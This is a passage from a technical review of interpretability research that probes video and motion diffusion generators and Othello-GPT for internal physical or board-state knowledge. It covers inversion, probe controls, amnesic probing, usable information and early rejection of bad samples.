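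VideoMAEv2 looks much better when tested with probes than with the surprise test. Joseph and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA, to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. Accuracy was near chance through the first third of the network, then rose sharply to between about 85% and 95%. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not do so reliably.

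A network can therefore fail the surprise test and still contain the information. One likely reason is that pixel error adds up mistakes over the whole picture, and a small object that fails to reappear changes few pixels. The probes also had an advantage over V-JEPA's predictor because they trained on labelled examples of impossible clips.

### Getting a finished video into a generator

To fit such probes to a diffusion model, researchers need its activations for clips with known labels. V-JEPA's encoder can process a finished clip directly, but a diffusion model takes a noisy latent as input.

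The simplest solution is to add random noise to the clip's latent and run the network once, as Zhan and colleagues did with photographs. The network was trained on millions of such mixtures, so the input resembles its training data. But the noise is unrelated to the clip, so when the mixture is mostly noise, sampling from it could produce a quite different video. The clip's label may then not describe the scene the network is starting to construct.

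The alternative is to run the sampler backwards, which researchers call inversion. A sampler without added randomness turns each starting noise into one particular video, so a finished video should lead back to the noise that would have produced it. If z(t) is the latent, with t again running from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean), v is the velocity the network predicts and h is the size of a step, the two directions are

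forwards: z(t + h) = z(t) + h·v(z(t), t)

backwards: z(t) ≈ z(t + h) − h·v(z(t + h), t + h)

The backward step is approximate because it uses the velocity at the later point, while an exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is unknown. Suppose the latent is a single number and the velocity always equals that number. A forward step of 0.5 takes 1 to 1.5, but the backward step returns to 0.75. With a step of 0.1, the latent goes from 1 to 1.1 and back to 0.99. Over the whole path, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size.

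Inversion has two less obvious risks. A good generator would seldom produce an impossible clip, so inverting one may yield unusual latents, and a probe could detect that they are unusual without detecting anything about physics. Each backward step also updates the latent using the network's own prediction. After 50 steps, the latent reflects 50 passes through the network, so a probe may read something that no single pass computes.

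### Plausibility in three generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used small versions of three generators (Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video) to invert clips from IntPhys and InfLevel in 100 steps. They averaged each transformer layer's activations over all positions and fitted a linear probe to each layer. Halfway through the inversion, the probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan classified 81.27% of clips correctly on average, compared with 71.36% for the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat all four encoders in the comparison. Probes on the compressed latents scored at chance, although researchers dispute whether those latents lack the information.

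These percentages are averages over blocks, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage because the first third of its blocks were near chance in Joseph and colleagues' experiments. A network with a third of its blocks at 50% and the rest at 85% would average 73%, close to V-JEPA 2's actual score, but someone using it would pick a good block. Wan's best block reached 88.9%, within the range Joseph and colleagues found for the better layers of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. The ten-point gap may therefore reflect how many blocks contain the signal more than how clear it is in the best block.

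Esmati and colleagues also tested the networks on IntPhys 2, a harder successor with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. Every network scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. These results are more modest, but they still count against the view that a network must predict in representation space to acquire this information.

Probe accuracy depended heavily on the number of inversion steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still regenerated the original video with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy on Wan fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and a more accurate method of taking the 20 steps restored part of it. Because a faithful reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful activations, it is worth varying the number of steps when using inversion.

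Esmati and colleagues interpret the drop to mean that the physical information is specific to the exact path from noise to video. That seems too strong, because Kneifl and colleagues got good readings of physical quantities after simply adding random noise to clips, which doesn't follow that path. Coarse inversion may instead produce latents of a kind the network wasn't trained on, neither on the generator's own path nor ordinary mixtures of a clip and random noise.

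The researchers then tested which blocks affect the physics of the output. They regenerated 180 plausible scenes while adding noise to the activations of one block at a time, inverted the new videos, and used the probes to judge how plausible they were. In Wan, noise did the most damage in blocks 3 to 5, although plausibility was most decodable in block 22 of 30. CogVideoX was most sensitive to noise in its first few blocks, while plausibility was most decodable in block 21. LTX-Video was sensitive in its first and last blocks, and plausibility was most decodable in the middle ones.

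The best place to read a fact may therefore not be the best place to change it. But the experiment doesn't show that the early blocks compute the physics. Noise in an early block disturbs everything later blocks do with its output, including processing unrelated to physics, and a probe trained on intact clips could mistake this general damage for implausibility.

### Why LTX-Video can rank near the top or last

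Another study from June 2026, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict these results. It compared the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video with five encoders on IntPhys 2 and on MVP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical clips with opposite answers. It used both linear probes on averaged activations and attentive probes, which are small transformers that receive the activations at every position.

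An IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe gets credit only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would do this in one scene out of six. For MVP, the probe must classify both clips of a pair correctly, which independent guesses would do a quarter of the time. The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs that the probe got right using each network's best layer.

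| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

LTX-Video ranks first on MVP and a close second on IntPhys 2 with linear probes, but last on both with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, so the choice of probe explains much of the disagreement. The choice of clips explains less, since more than half of the MVP pairs in this experiment came from InfLevel, which Esmati and colleagues also used.

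Scoring by scene rather than by clip makes the remaining difference look larger. In one run, the attentive probe on LTX-Video classified 64% of the IntPhys 2 clips correctly but got only 43% of the scenes right. The 64% falls within the range that Esmati and colleagues reported for the same benchmark, so the two papers roughly agree about the generator. They disagree about the encoders, where attentive probes classified 73% to 83% of clips correctly. These scores are also uncertain, because the test set had only 51 scenes, so a single scene changes the scene score by about two points, and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across three runs.

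The encoders may have benefited more from attentive probes because their activations keep more detail about time. Punzo and colleagues gave every network 16 frames per clip. V-JEPA packs only two frames together, while LTX-Video's autoencoder packs eight into each latent frame, which leaves a probe very few moments to compare. Esmati and colleagues gave LTX-Video 97 frames. The two studies also used different versions of LTX-Video, and the one Punzo and colleagues used had been distilled by its developers.

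As with depth, a more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself, here by detecting that an object has vanished between frames. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probes with random labels, performance fell to about chance or below, so the structure of the benchmark alone can't explain the probes' success. But this test doesn't show whether the probe or the network determines that the clip is impossible.

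They also shuffled the frames before giving them to the networks. LTX-Video's score on MVP with the attentive probe fell by 49 points, so it depended heavily on the order of events. V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 did not fall. The probe may have used cues that don't depend on order, such as an object that appears in some frames but not others. "Plausibility" can therefore mean different things on these benchmarks, and an overseer would usually need to know something more specific about the scene.

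### Speed and gravity at the ball itself

Kneifl and colleagues therefore probed for quantities with exact values. They simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air with a different strength of gravity in each video. They added noise to the videos' latents and fed the noisy latents to Open-Sora 2.0 and larger versions of Wan and CogVideoX. Each generator also received the clean first frame and an empty prompt.

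They fitted ridge probes, as in the regression for depth, to two kinds of average, one over all positions in the video and the other over only a small disc around the ball (about 1–2% of the positions). As a baseline, they fitted the same probe to the noisy latent and the first frame, averaged over the same disc. The scores below are R² at a noise level where signal and noise are equally strong. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

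| Quantity and generator | Input, at the ball | Activations, all positions | Activations, at the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed, Wan | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Rolling speed, CogVideoX | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Rolling speed, Open-Sora | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Gravity, Wan | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Gravity, CogVideoX | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Gravity, Open-Sora | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The result for speed is not very informative, because a linear probe can recover most of that information from the input. The same caution applies to a smaller experiment by Esmati and colleagues, in which linear probes recovered a ball's starting position and velocity almost perfectly from clips made with Kang and colleagues' simulator. The result for gravity is better evidence that the network computes something, because the probe does badly on the input and well on the activations. The simulated gravity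 was also only about a fiftieth as strong as Earth's, so the network could not have found the right value by assuming that objects fall as they do on Earth.

Gravity was readable even from a single latent frame. In Wan and Open-Sora, such a frame covers four video frames, or an eighth of a second from the first to the last. With gravity at 0.2 metres per second squared, the ball's path over that time departs from a straight line by only

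0.2 × 0.125² / 8 ≈ 0.0004 metres

or 0.4 millimetres, for a ball at least 16 centimetres wide. A probe on one clean latent frame scored between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on the generator. On the activations for the same frame, it scored between 0.41 and 0.81. The transformer must have combined information from other frames and stored the result at the ball's own position.

Information about the future can reach a frame in the same way. In the collision videos, probes that predicted the balls' speeds after contact from the activations before it achieved 51–80% of the score of probes on the later frames. This isn't evidence of forecasting, because the network received the whole noisy clip at once, including the part after the collision.

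In Wan and CogVideoX, speed and direction were readable even when the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal and the baseline was at chance. The input still contained the information, spread across about two million numbers in Wan's case. Each number holds almost none of it, but a network that has learned how objects move can combine them.

The disc may have contributed to some of these scores, because the simulator placed it on the ball's true path. Kneifl and colleagues checked this with a decoy disc that followed a mirror image of the path. Probes could still read some directional information from the decoy, though less than from the ball. When the decoy stayed still, the scores dropped sharply. An overseer of a real video would have to find the object before reading its tokens, which is even harder if the object is out of sight.

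### Moving the probes to new scenes

A probe could succeed in all these tests by learning something specific to one simulated room. Kneifl and colleagues therefore changed the floor, replaced the ball with a drinks can, moved the camera to the side, or increased the number of colliding balls from two to five. They kept each probe's weights but used ten labelled videos from each new scene to adjust the scale and offset of its output.

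After this adjustment, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it fell from 0.84 to 0.30. Changes of viewpoint lowered accuracy the most. Probes that averaged over all positions still worked on the drinks can but were nearly useless after the other changes.

The results were much worse without the ten labelled videos. The median R² over all generators and changes was only 0.16, and nearly half of the scores were below zero. The predictions usually still ranked the videos well, with a median correlation of 0.90. An overseer who moves a probe to a new scene can therefore often use it to learn which of two balls is faster, but the estimated speeds may be badly wrong. These errors would matter most in unfamiliar scenes, where the overseer is least likely to have labelled examples.

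Transfer also doesn't establish that the network uses one set of motion variables for everything, as a video game's physics engine would. Joseph and colleagues looked for such sharing in V-JEPA 2 by comparing the weights of their probes for motion direction with those of their probes for plausibility. The overlap was 7–13%, about what they would expect from random weights. They infer that the network represents the two separately and doesn't reuse direction to compute plausibility.

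This inference seems too strong. A network could use direction to work out whether a path is possible and then store the answer in unrelated activations. The two tasks do share some computation, however. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby positions and moments in the layers where direction and plausibility become readable, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on plausibility fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. Their experiments covered only encoders, so generators may be organised differently.

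### Steering the ball

Reading motion from a finished video is easier than generating correct motion, which partly explains why a generator can encode physical states and still produce bad physics. The balls' motion came from a simulator that already followed physical laws, so the generators only had to register it. As Kneifl and colleagues point out, their probes read physical states and don't test whether the laws connecting those states hold. A generator could represent a ball's speed accurately at every moment and still produce videos in which the speed changes for no reason.

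Kneifl and colleagues edited activations during generation to test whether generators use the information that the probes read. They started with 52 noise samples from which each generator normally produced a video of a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they rotated the activations of one block about a quarter of the way towards a probe's pattern for rolling right. A separate program tracked the ball in the finished video. For comparison, they also left the activations unchanged and asked for a ball rolling right in the prompt.

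| Generator | Rolled right after the edit | Rolled right after the prompt | Still rolled left after the opposite edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 45% | 30% | 77% |
| CogVideoX | 35% | 2% | 50% |
| Open-Sora | 31% | 4% | 33% |

The opposite edit, towards rolling left, never made a ball roll right. The effect therefore depends on the pattern that the probe found, and the generators do use something in it. But the opposite edit should have left the balls rolling left, and the tracking program often could not classify their motion, including in two-thirds of Open-Sora's videos. Edits of this strength evidently often disturb the motion or damage the video.

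It is also unclear whether the edit changes a variable for the ball's direction. The pattern has a separate vector for every position and moment in the video, so adding it could place ball-like activations along a path to the right, much as Chen and colleagues moved objects in still pictures by shifting a mask. A variable for direction should work at the ball's position, wherever the ball is. When Kneifl and colleagues applied a single vector at every position, weak edits had no effect and strong ones ruined the video before the ball changed course. They suggest applying the vector only at the ball, but this requires tracking a ball that the model hasn't finished generating.

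The direction of motion may be difficult to change with one vector. In V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues found that editing along one probe's weights left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Editing along dozens of independent probes at once brought the decoded direction within half a degree of the target. V-JEPA 2's encoder produces no video, so this experiment shows only what it takes to change a probe's reading.

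Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed or gravity. Their good probes for these quantities used averaged activations, which don't show where to make the edit. A probe that does show this needs separate weights for each position. Wan has 32,760 positions in a clip of this size, and 200 videos were too few to fit such a probe.

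## Checking whether a probe found knowledge that the output hides

Esmati and colleagues concluded from their probes that video generators "know more than they show", but a high probe score could have other explanations. The probe may have learned from its labelled examples to work out the answer itself. The information may have been just as available in the network's input. Or the output may contain the information too, and seem less informative only because researchers read it with a cruder tool.

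### What a probe can learn by itself

Activations usually preserve most of the input, so a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same whatever the word's role in the sentence. ELMo's training gave it no information about these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

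| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but over 21 points better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

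A control task should offer the same shortcut as the real task. To test a probe for depth in photographs, a researcher could assign a random depth to each position in the picture. A probe that learns those depths can recognise position, so it could also be using position to guess the real depths. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on a language model's reasoning steps. Its probes predict success, which is more common early in the chain than late, so position could help them guess. A further control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average, so they were using more than position.

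*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity, meaning a large gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can score well on random tags because the representation contains the identity of each word, which is most of what the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

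Probing an untrained copy of the network, as Chen and colleagues did for depth, shows how much the network's design alone contributes to a probe's score. To account for the input, researchers often subtract the score of a probe on the input from the score of a probe on the activations, but this can mislead. If the activations recorded a word's part of speech only when it was unusual for that word, a probe on them would do worse than a probe on the word itself, even though they contain exactly the information the word lacks. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore train one probe on the input alone and another on the input plus the activations. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activations add. In the language model RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers, but the conditional comparison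 showed that only the part already available in the input layer fades.

### Removing a variable to test whether the network uses it

None of these controls shows that a network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers can remove a variable as well as edit it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed variables from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe to the activations just before BERT made its prediction, then deleted the directions the probe read. They fitted a new probe to what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

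| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information from BERT did not hurt its performance. BERT may still have used the information in earlier layers, which this removal doesn't affect. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the removal hurt performance.

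Removing a property can also remove other information from the network. The full test therefore includes restoring the property and checking that performance recovers, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains.

Deleting only one direction can remove too little. Suppose a network stores a fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence models that tracked variables such as the depth of nested brackets, and found that probes refitted after a deletion recovered their accuracy in every case tested. Repeated removal reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size. Removing the variable did the most damage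 at a different layer from the one where it was easiest to read. Esmati and colleagues also found this mismatch when they added noise to video generators.

### Why the clean estimate can't contain more than the activations

A variable that a network uses could also be plain in its output, so Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge by comparing the activations of motion generators with the generators' own estimates of the clean motion. The generators were two versions of MDM, which take 50 and 1,000 denoising steps, and MotionDiffuse, which has a different design. Each turns a sentence into six seconds of human movement. Every physical label can be calculated from the joint positions, so no other network has to supply it.

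Let I(y; X) be the Shannon information that X contains about an outcome y, meaning how much X reduces the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computing power. For MDM,

I(y; clean estimate) ≤ I(y; activations, noisy input) ≤ I(y; noisy input, text)

Both steps follow from the data-processing inequality. Computing something from data cannot add information about anything else, because anyone with the data could do the same computation. MDM computes its estimate from the activations and the noisy input, and it computes the activations from the noisy input and the text. MotionDiffuse feeds the text into every layer, so its middle term must also include the text.

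Shannon information therefore makes "knows more than it shows" true by default, with no indication of how much more. It also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the decrypted one. They define the usable information for a family V of readers, such as all linear probes, as

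I_V(X → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | X)

where H_V(y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the family can achieve from X, and H_V(y) is the lowest loss without it.

Suppose a and b are independent coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1, and y is whether they differ. The tosses determine y, so they contain one bit of information about it, but no weighted sum of a and b predicts y better than chance. If a network computes |a − b|, a linear probe can read y perfectly from the result. The usable information has risen from zero to one bit, although the Shannon information hasn't changed. A probe that does better on activations than on the estimate may therefore show only that the network made the same information easier to read.

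### Giving the estimate an equally good reader

The usual comparison did seem to reveal hidden knowledge. One of the labels was dynamic balance, which depends on where the body's centre of mass is heading:

shifted centre = position + velocity / √(g/h)

Here g is gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. At a height of one metre and a speed of one metre per second, the centre shifts forward by about 32 centimetres. The label is the distance from the shifted centre to the edge of the area supported by the feet. A fifth of the way through denoising in the 50-step MDM, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. Calculating balance directly from the clean estimate gave 0.78, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.72.

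Ghorbani then tuned readers of the estimate and of the layers in the same way. He chose among ridge probes and small neural networks in five configurations, using validation prompts kept out of training. The inputs to the estimate's readers also included the physical quantities calculated from it. Another reader used the estimate and a layer together, with the option to leave out the layer if that worked better on the validation prompts. The table shows the results for the 50-step MDM a fifth of the way through denoising.

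| Fact about the final motion | Layer | Estimate | Estimate and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance (R²) | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Whether the body is in flight (AUC) | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.427 | 0.351 | 0.428 |

For balance and flight, adding a layer gained at most 0.01 in any of the three models. The estimate already contained the information, partly in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

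A gain of zero is convincing only if the method could have found a real one. To test this, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the activations, just strong enough for a linear reader to improve R² for balance by 0.005. The procedure measured a gain of 0.013 with the planted signal, compared with 0.000 for the real activations. For flight, the overall AUC was so close to its ceiling that planted signals did not register even when they were stronger. They became detectable after Ghorbani subtracted the average for each prompt and frame, which leaves only differences between samples of the same prompt at the same moment. The real activations added nothing by this measure either.

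The amount of training data can reverse the comparison. With 25 training prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate scored higher (0.78) than the tuned readers of the estimate (0.76) and the layer (0.62). A pilot study with few prompts had also suggested the opposite result. Many probing studies of video are about as small.

### Jumps fall at a rate the estimate doesn't yet show

The fall rate was the clear exception. To measure it, Ghorbani fitted a parabola to the height of the centre of mass while the body was in the air. A real jump should give about 9.81 metres per second squared. The test used a separate set of 245 prompts about jumping, hopping and similar actions, because most prompts produced few falling bodies.

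Adding a layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428. This converts into usable information because a reader that predicts a Gaussian distribution has a best average loss of ½ ln(2πe·M), where M is its mean squared error, equal to (1 − R²) times the variance of the label. Subtracting the loss with the layer from the loss without it cancels everything except

½ ln[(1 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.428)] = ½ ln(1.135) ≈ 0.063 nats

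or about 0.09 bits. The generated fall rates have a standard deviation of 2.24 metres per second squared, so the typical error drops from about 1.80 to 1.69. This is a small improvement, but it held up when Ghorbani compared samples within prompts, gave the reader the text, or let it see the whole motion instead of one frame.

The gain was about the same in the 1,000-step MDM. In MotionDiffuse it was only 0.025, and it disappeared in one of two refits. The gain also shrank during denoising. In MDM it fell to 0.043 40% of the way through and was below 0.02 by 60%. Some decline was inevitable because the final estimate determines the finished motion, which determines the fall rate. The experiment measures how early the information appears in the layers and how much later it appears in the estimate.

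### Reading the compressed video latent again

The same distinction affects the claim that video generators build their knowledge of physics. Linear probes on the compressed latent scored at chance, so Esmati and colleagues inferred that the transformer had built the information about plausibility.

Ghorbani tested this inference by encoding 360 IntPhys clips with Wan's autoencoder. Averaging the latent over the whole clip led to chance performance, as expected, because the average doesn't depend on frame order. Linear readouts that kept the frame order, with or without a coarse 4 × 4 grid of positions, also stayed near chance. Ghorbani then took the absolute change in each grid cell from one latent frame to the next. A linear readout of these changes rated the possible clip above the impossible one in 77.9% of pairs from the same scenario, where chance is 50%. A vanishing object causes a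 sudden change in one region. A weighted sum of the latent values can include that change but can't ignore its sign, which is the same problem as with the two coins.

The latent therefore does contain information about plausibility. The transformer's activations in Esmati and colleagues' experiment depend only on the latent and the prompt, so they can't contain more information about plausibility than those two inputs together. Similarly, the information about gravity that Kneifl and colleagues read from Wan must already have been in the noisy clip and first frame they gave it.

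The transformer still seems to help. The best readout of the latent was right 62.1% of the time when judging clips one at a time. Linear probes on the transformer averaged 81.27%, although that average also covers another benchmark. Ghorbani also had to reconstruct the original latent baseline from its description, because the published code didn't include it.

### Five checks before calling knowledge hidden

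Ghorbani recommends the following procedure for anyone who thinks a generator "knows more than it shows":

1. Read the clean estimate from the same denoising step, with the same kinds of reader and the same tuning as the activations. Measure what each layer adds, let the combined reader fall back to the estimate alone, and plant a weak signal to check that the method would detect it.
2. Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, and the same frame where timing could help, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the prompt. Repeat the comparison with less training data.
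3. Before concluding that the input lacks something, try simple fixed transformations of it, such as absolute changes.
4. Find out what makes the label vary. In Ghorbani's main data, about four-fifths of the frames with a gravity label came from bodies that hovered without falling, so a high score for "gravity" mostly measured whether a body was floating.
5. If the probe is meant to stop bad samples early, compare it with a score calculated from the decoded estimate, and work out how much a perfect detector would save.

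The negative result depends on the readers used. A stronger reader might extract more from the layers, which the data-processing inequality allows. Ghorbani added several analyses after seeing the first results and did not test whether the models use what the probes read. The study also covers only the motion of single bodies, in models much smaller than current video generators.

The labels also all describe the finished motion, so the output eventually shows every one of them. This limit matters more for the vault, because a finished video may never show where the ball behind the box is. Ghorbani's results don't rule out that activations contain such facts. Researchers could look for them with the same comparison, using the finished video in place of the clean estimate.

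### Stopping bad samples early

An overseer might reply that computing power is limited, so information that is easier to read is worth having even if the output also contains it. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that decrypting a document does useful work for the reader. One practical test is whether probes can pick out bad samples before the generator finishes them.

In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) trained small networks on a video generator's activations to predict whether people would judge a video physically plausible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68 on held-out videos. The researchers then started four videos from different noise, dropped the two with the lowest predicted plausibility after 20 of the 50 steps, and dropped one more after 30. This took 120 passes through the generator instead of 200. With CogVideoX-2B, the selected videos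 scored 0.515 on a physics benchmark, the same as when the researchers finished all four and used the same predictor to choose the best. Generation time fell by 37%, from 778 seconds to 490.

Dropping videos at random on the same schedule took 477 seconds, so the saving comes from the schedule. The predictor contributes by improving the quality of the surviving video. Random selection scored 0.490, and the difference of 0.025 may not be reliable. With Wan, the predictor gave kept and dropped videos nearly the same scores, yet the benchmark score rose from 0.569 to 0.612. Tang and colleagues attribute this to having several candidates. But a random choice among four videos is no better on average than a single video, so the rise may be mostly due to chance. With CogVideoX-5B, where the predictor separated the candidates better, selection raised the score by only 0.002.

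Tang and colleagues' steering results are more encouraging. When they nudged CogVideoX-5B's latents towards a higher predicted score during generation, in addition to selection, the benchmark score rose from 0.363 to 0.496, although steering brought no benefit with Wan. They compared probes on the activations with probes on the noisy latent, but not with a tuned reader of the clean estimate, so reading the estimate might have worked just as well.

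Early selection seems to work better for still pictures. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the final image from early attention patterns, with correlations above 0.7. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start five images per prompt, score them a fifth of the way through and finish only the best. If a fraction η of the steps comes before the check and K of N images continue, the cost relative to finishing them all is

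η + (1 − η)·K/N = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36

With Stable Diffusion 2, the five images averaged 0.49 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, while the selected image scored 1.59. All five images share a prompt, so recognising easy prompts can't explain the improvement. Guo and colleagues' probes also beat an ordinary image evaluator applied to the decoded estimate, according to Ghorbani. But the probes were trained on half-finished images and the evaluator wasn't, so an evaluator tuned on these estimates might still match them.

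Ghorbani made that comparison for floating, the most common physical error in MDM. A rule that needs no training stops generating a motion if its clean estimate shows floating a fifth of the way through. In the 50-step model, 80% of the motions the rule flagged ended up floating, and it caught 59% of all floating motions. Across both versions of MDM, the rule saved 3% to 10% of the computation compared with finishing each motion and then checking it. A probe on the activations saved about as much.

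Even a perfect detector could not save much here, because most motions are fine. About 9.4% of the 50-step model's motions float. If each request gets at most two attempts, checking finished motions costs 1.094 full runs on average. A perfect detector would replace the failed first attempts with partial runs costing 22% as much, and save

0.78 × 0.094 / 1.094 ≈ 6.7%

Guo and colleagues save far more because they discard four of every five images, including good ones.

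The best evidence for the reply comes from driving. The planners in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) generate several candidate paths by diffusion, and probes on their activations choose one after the first denoising step. With N candidates and T steps, finishing only the chosen path takes N + T − 1 network evaluations instead of N × T, or 17 instead of 80 for 8 candidates and 10 steps. Ghorbani reports that in three of four settings the probes chose better paths than a score based on the true quality of the clean estimate. That baseline is demanding, but a tuned predictor might still use the estimate to predict the final path's quality more accurately. In simulated driving, two of the planners made more progress and got higher average scores with this method, though Ghorbani cautions that such gains don't imply consistently safer driving.

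## Testing whether a text generator's world is coherent

Board games and street maps are simpler than the world in a driving video because experimenters can know every possible state and every legal move. So they can test whether a probe reads the state correctly and whether everything a text generator produces is consistent with a single world.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 and D6, with no information about the board, colours or rules.

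The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a second network without any games that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

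To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing and extra moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never trained on such positions, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like a board.

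The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The linear probes' accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour depends on whether two things match. A weighted sum can't compute that, which is also why a linear probe couldn't read whether the two coin tosses differed.

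Using the right variable also made it simpler to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed "yours" to "mine" by adding one vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout from game records.

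A network doesn't always use a board that can be read from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of smaller versions of Othello-GPT, found that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer network. Editing this internal board changed the moves as expected in a four-layer network, but not in the one-layer network.

### One board or many local rules

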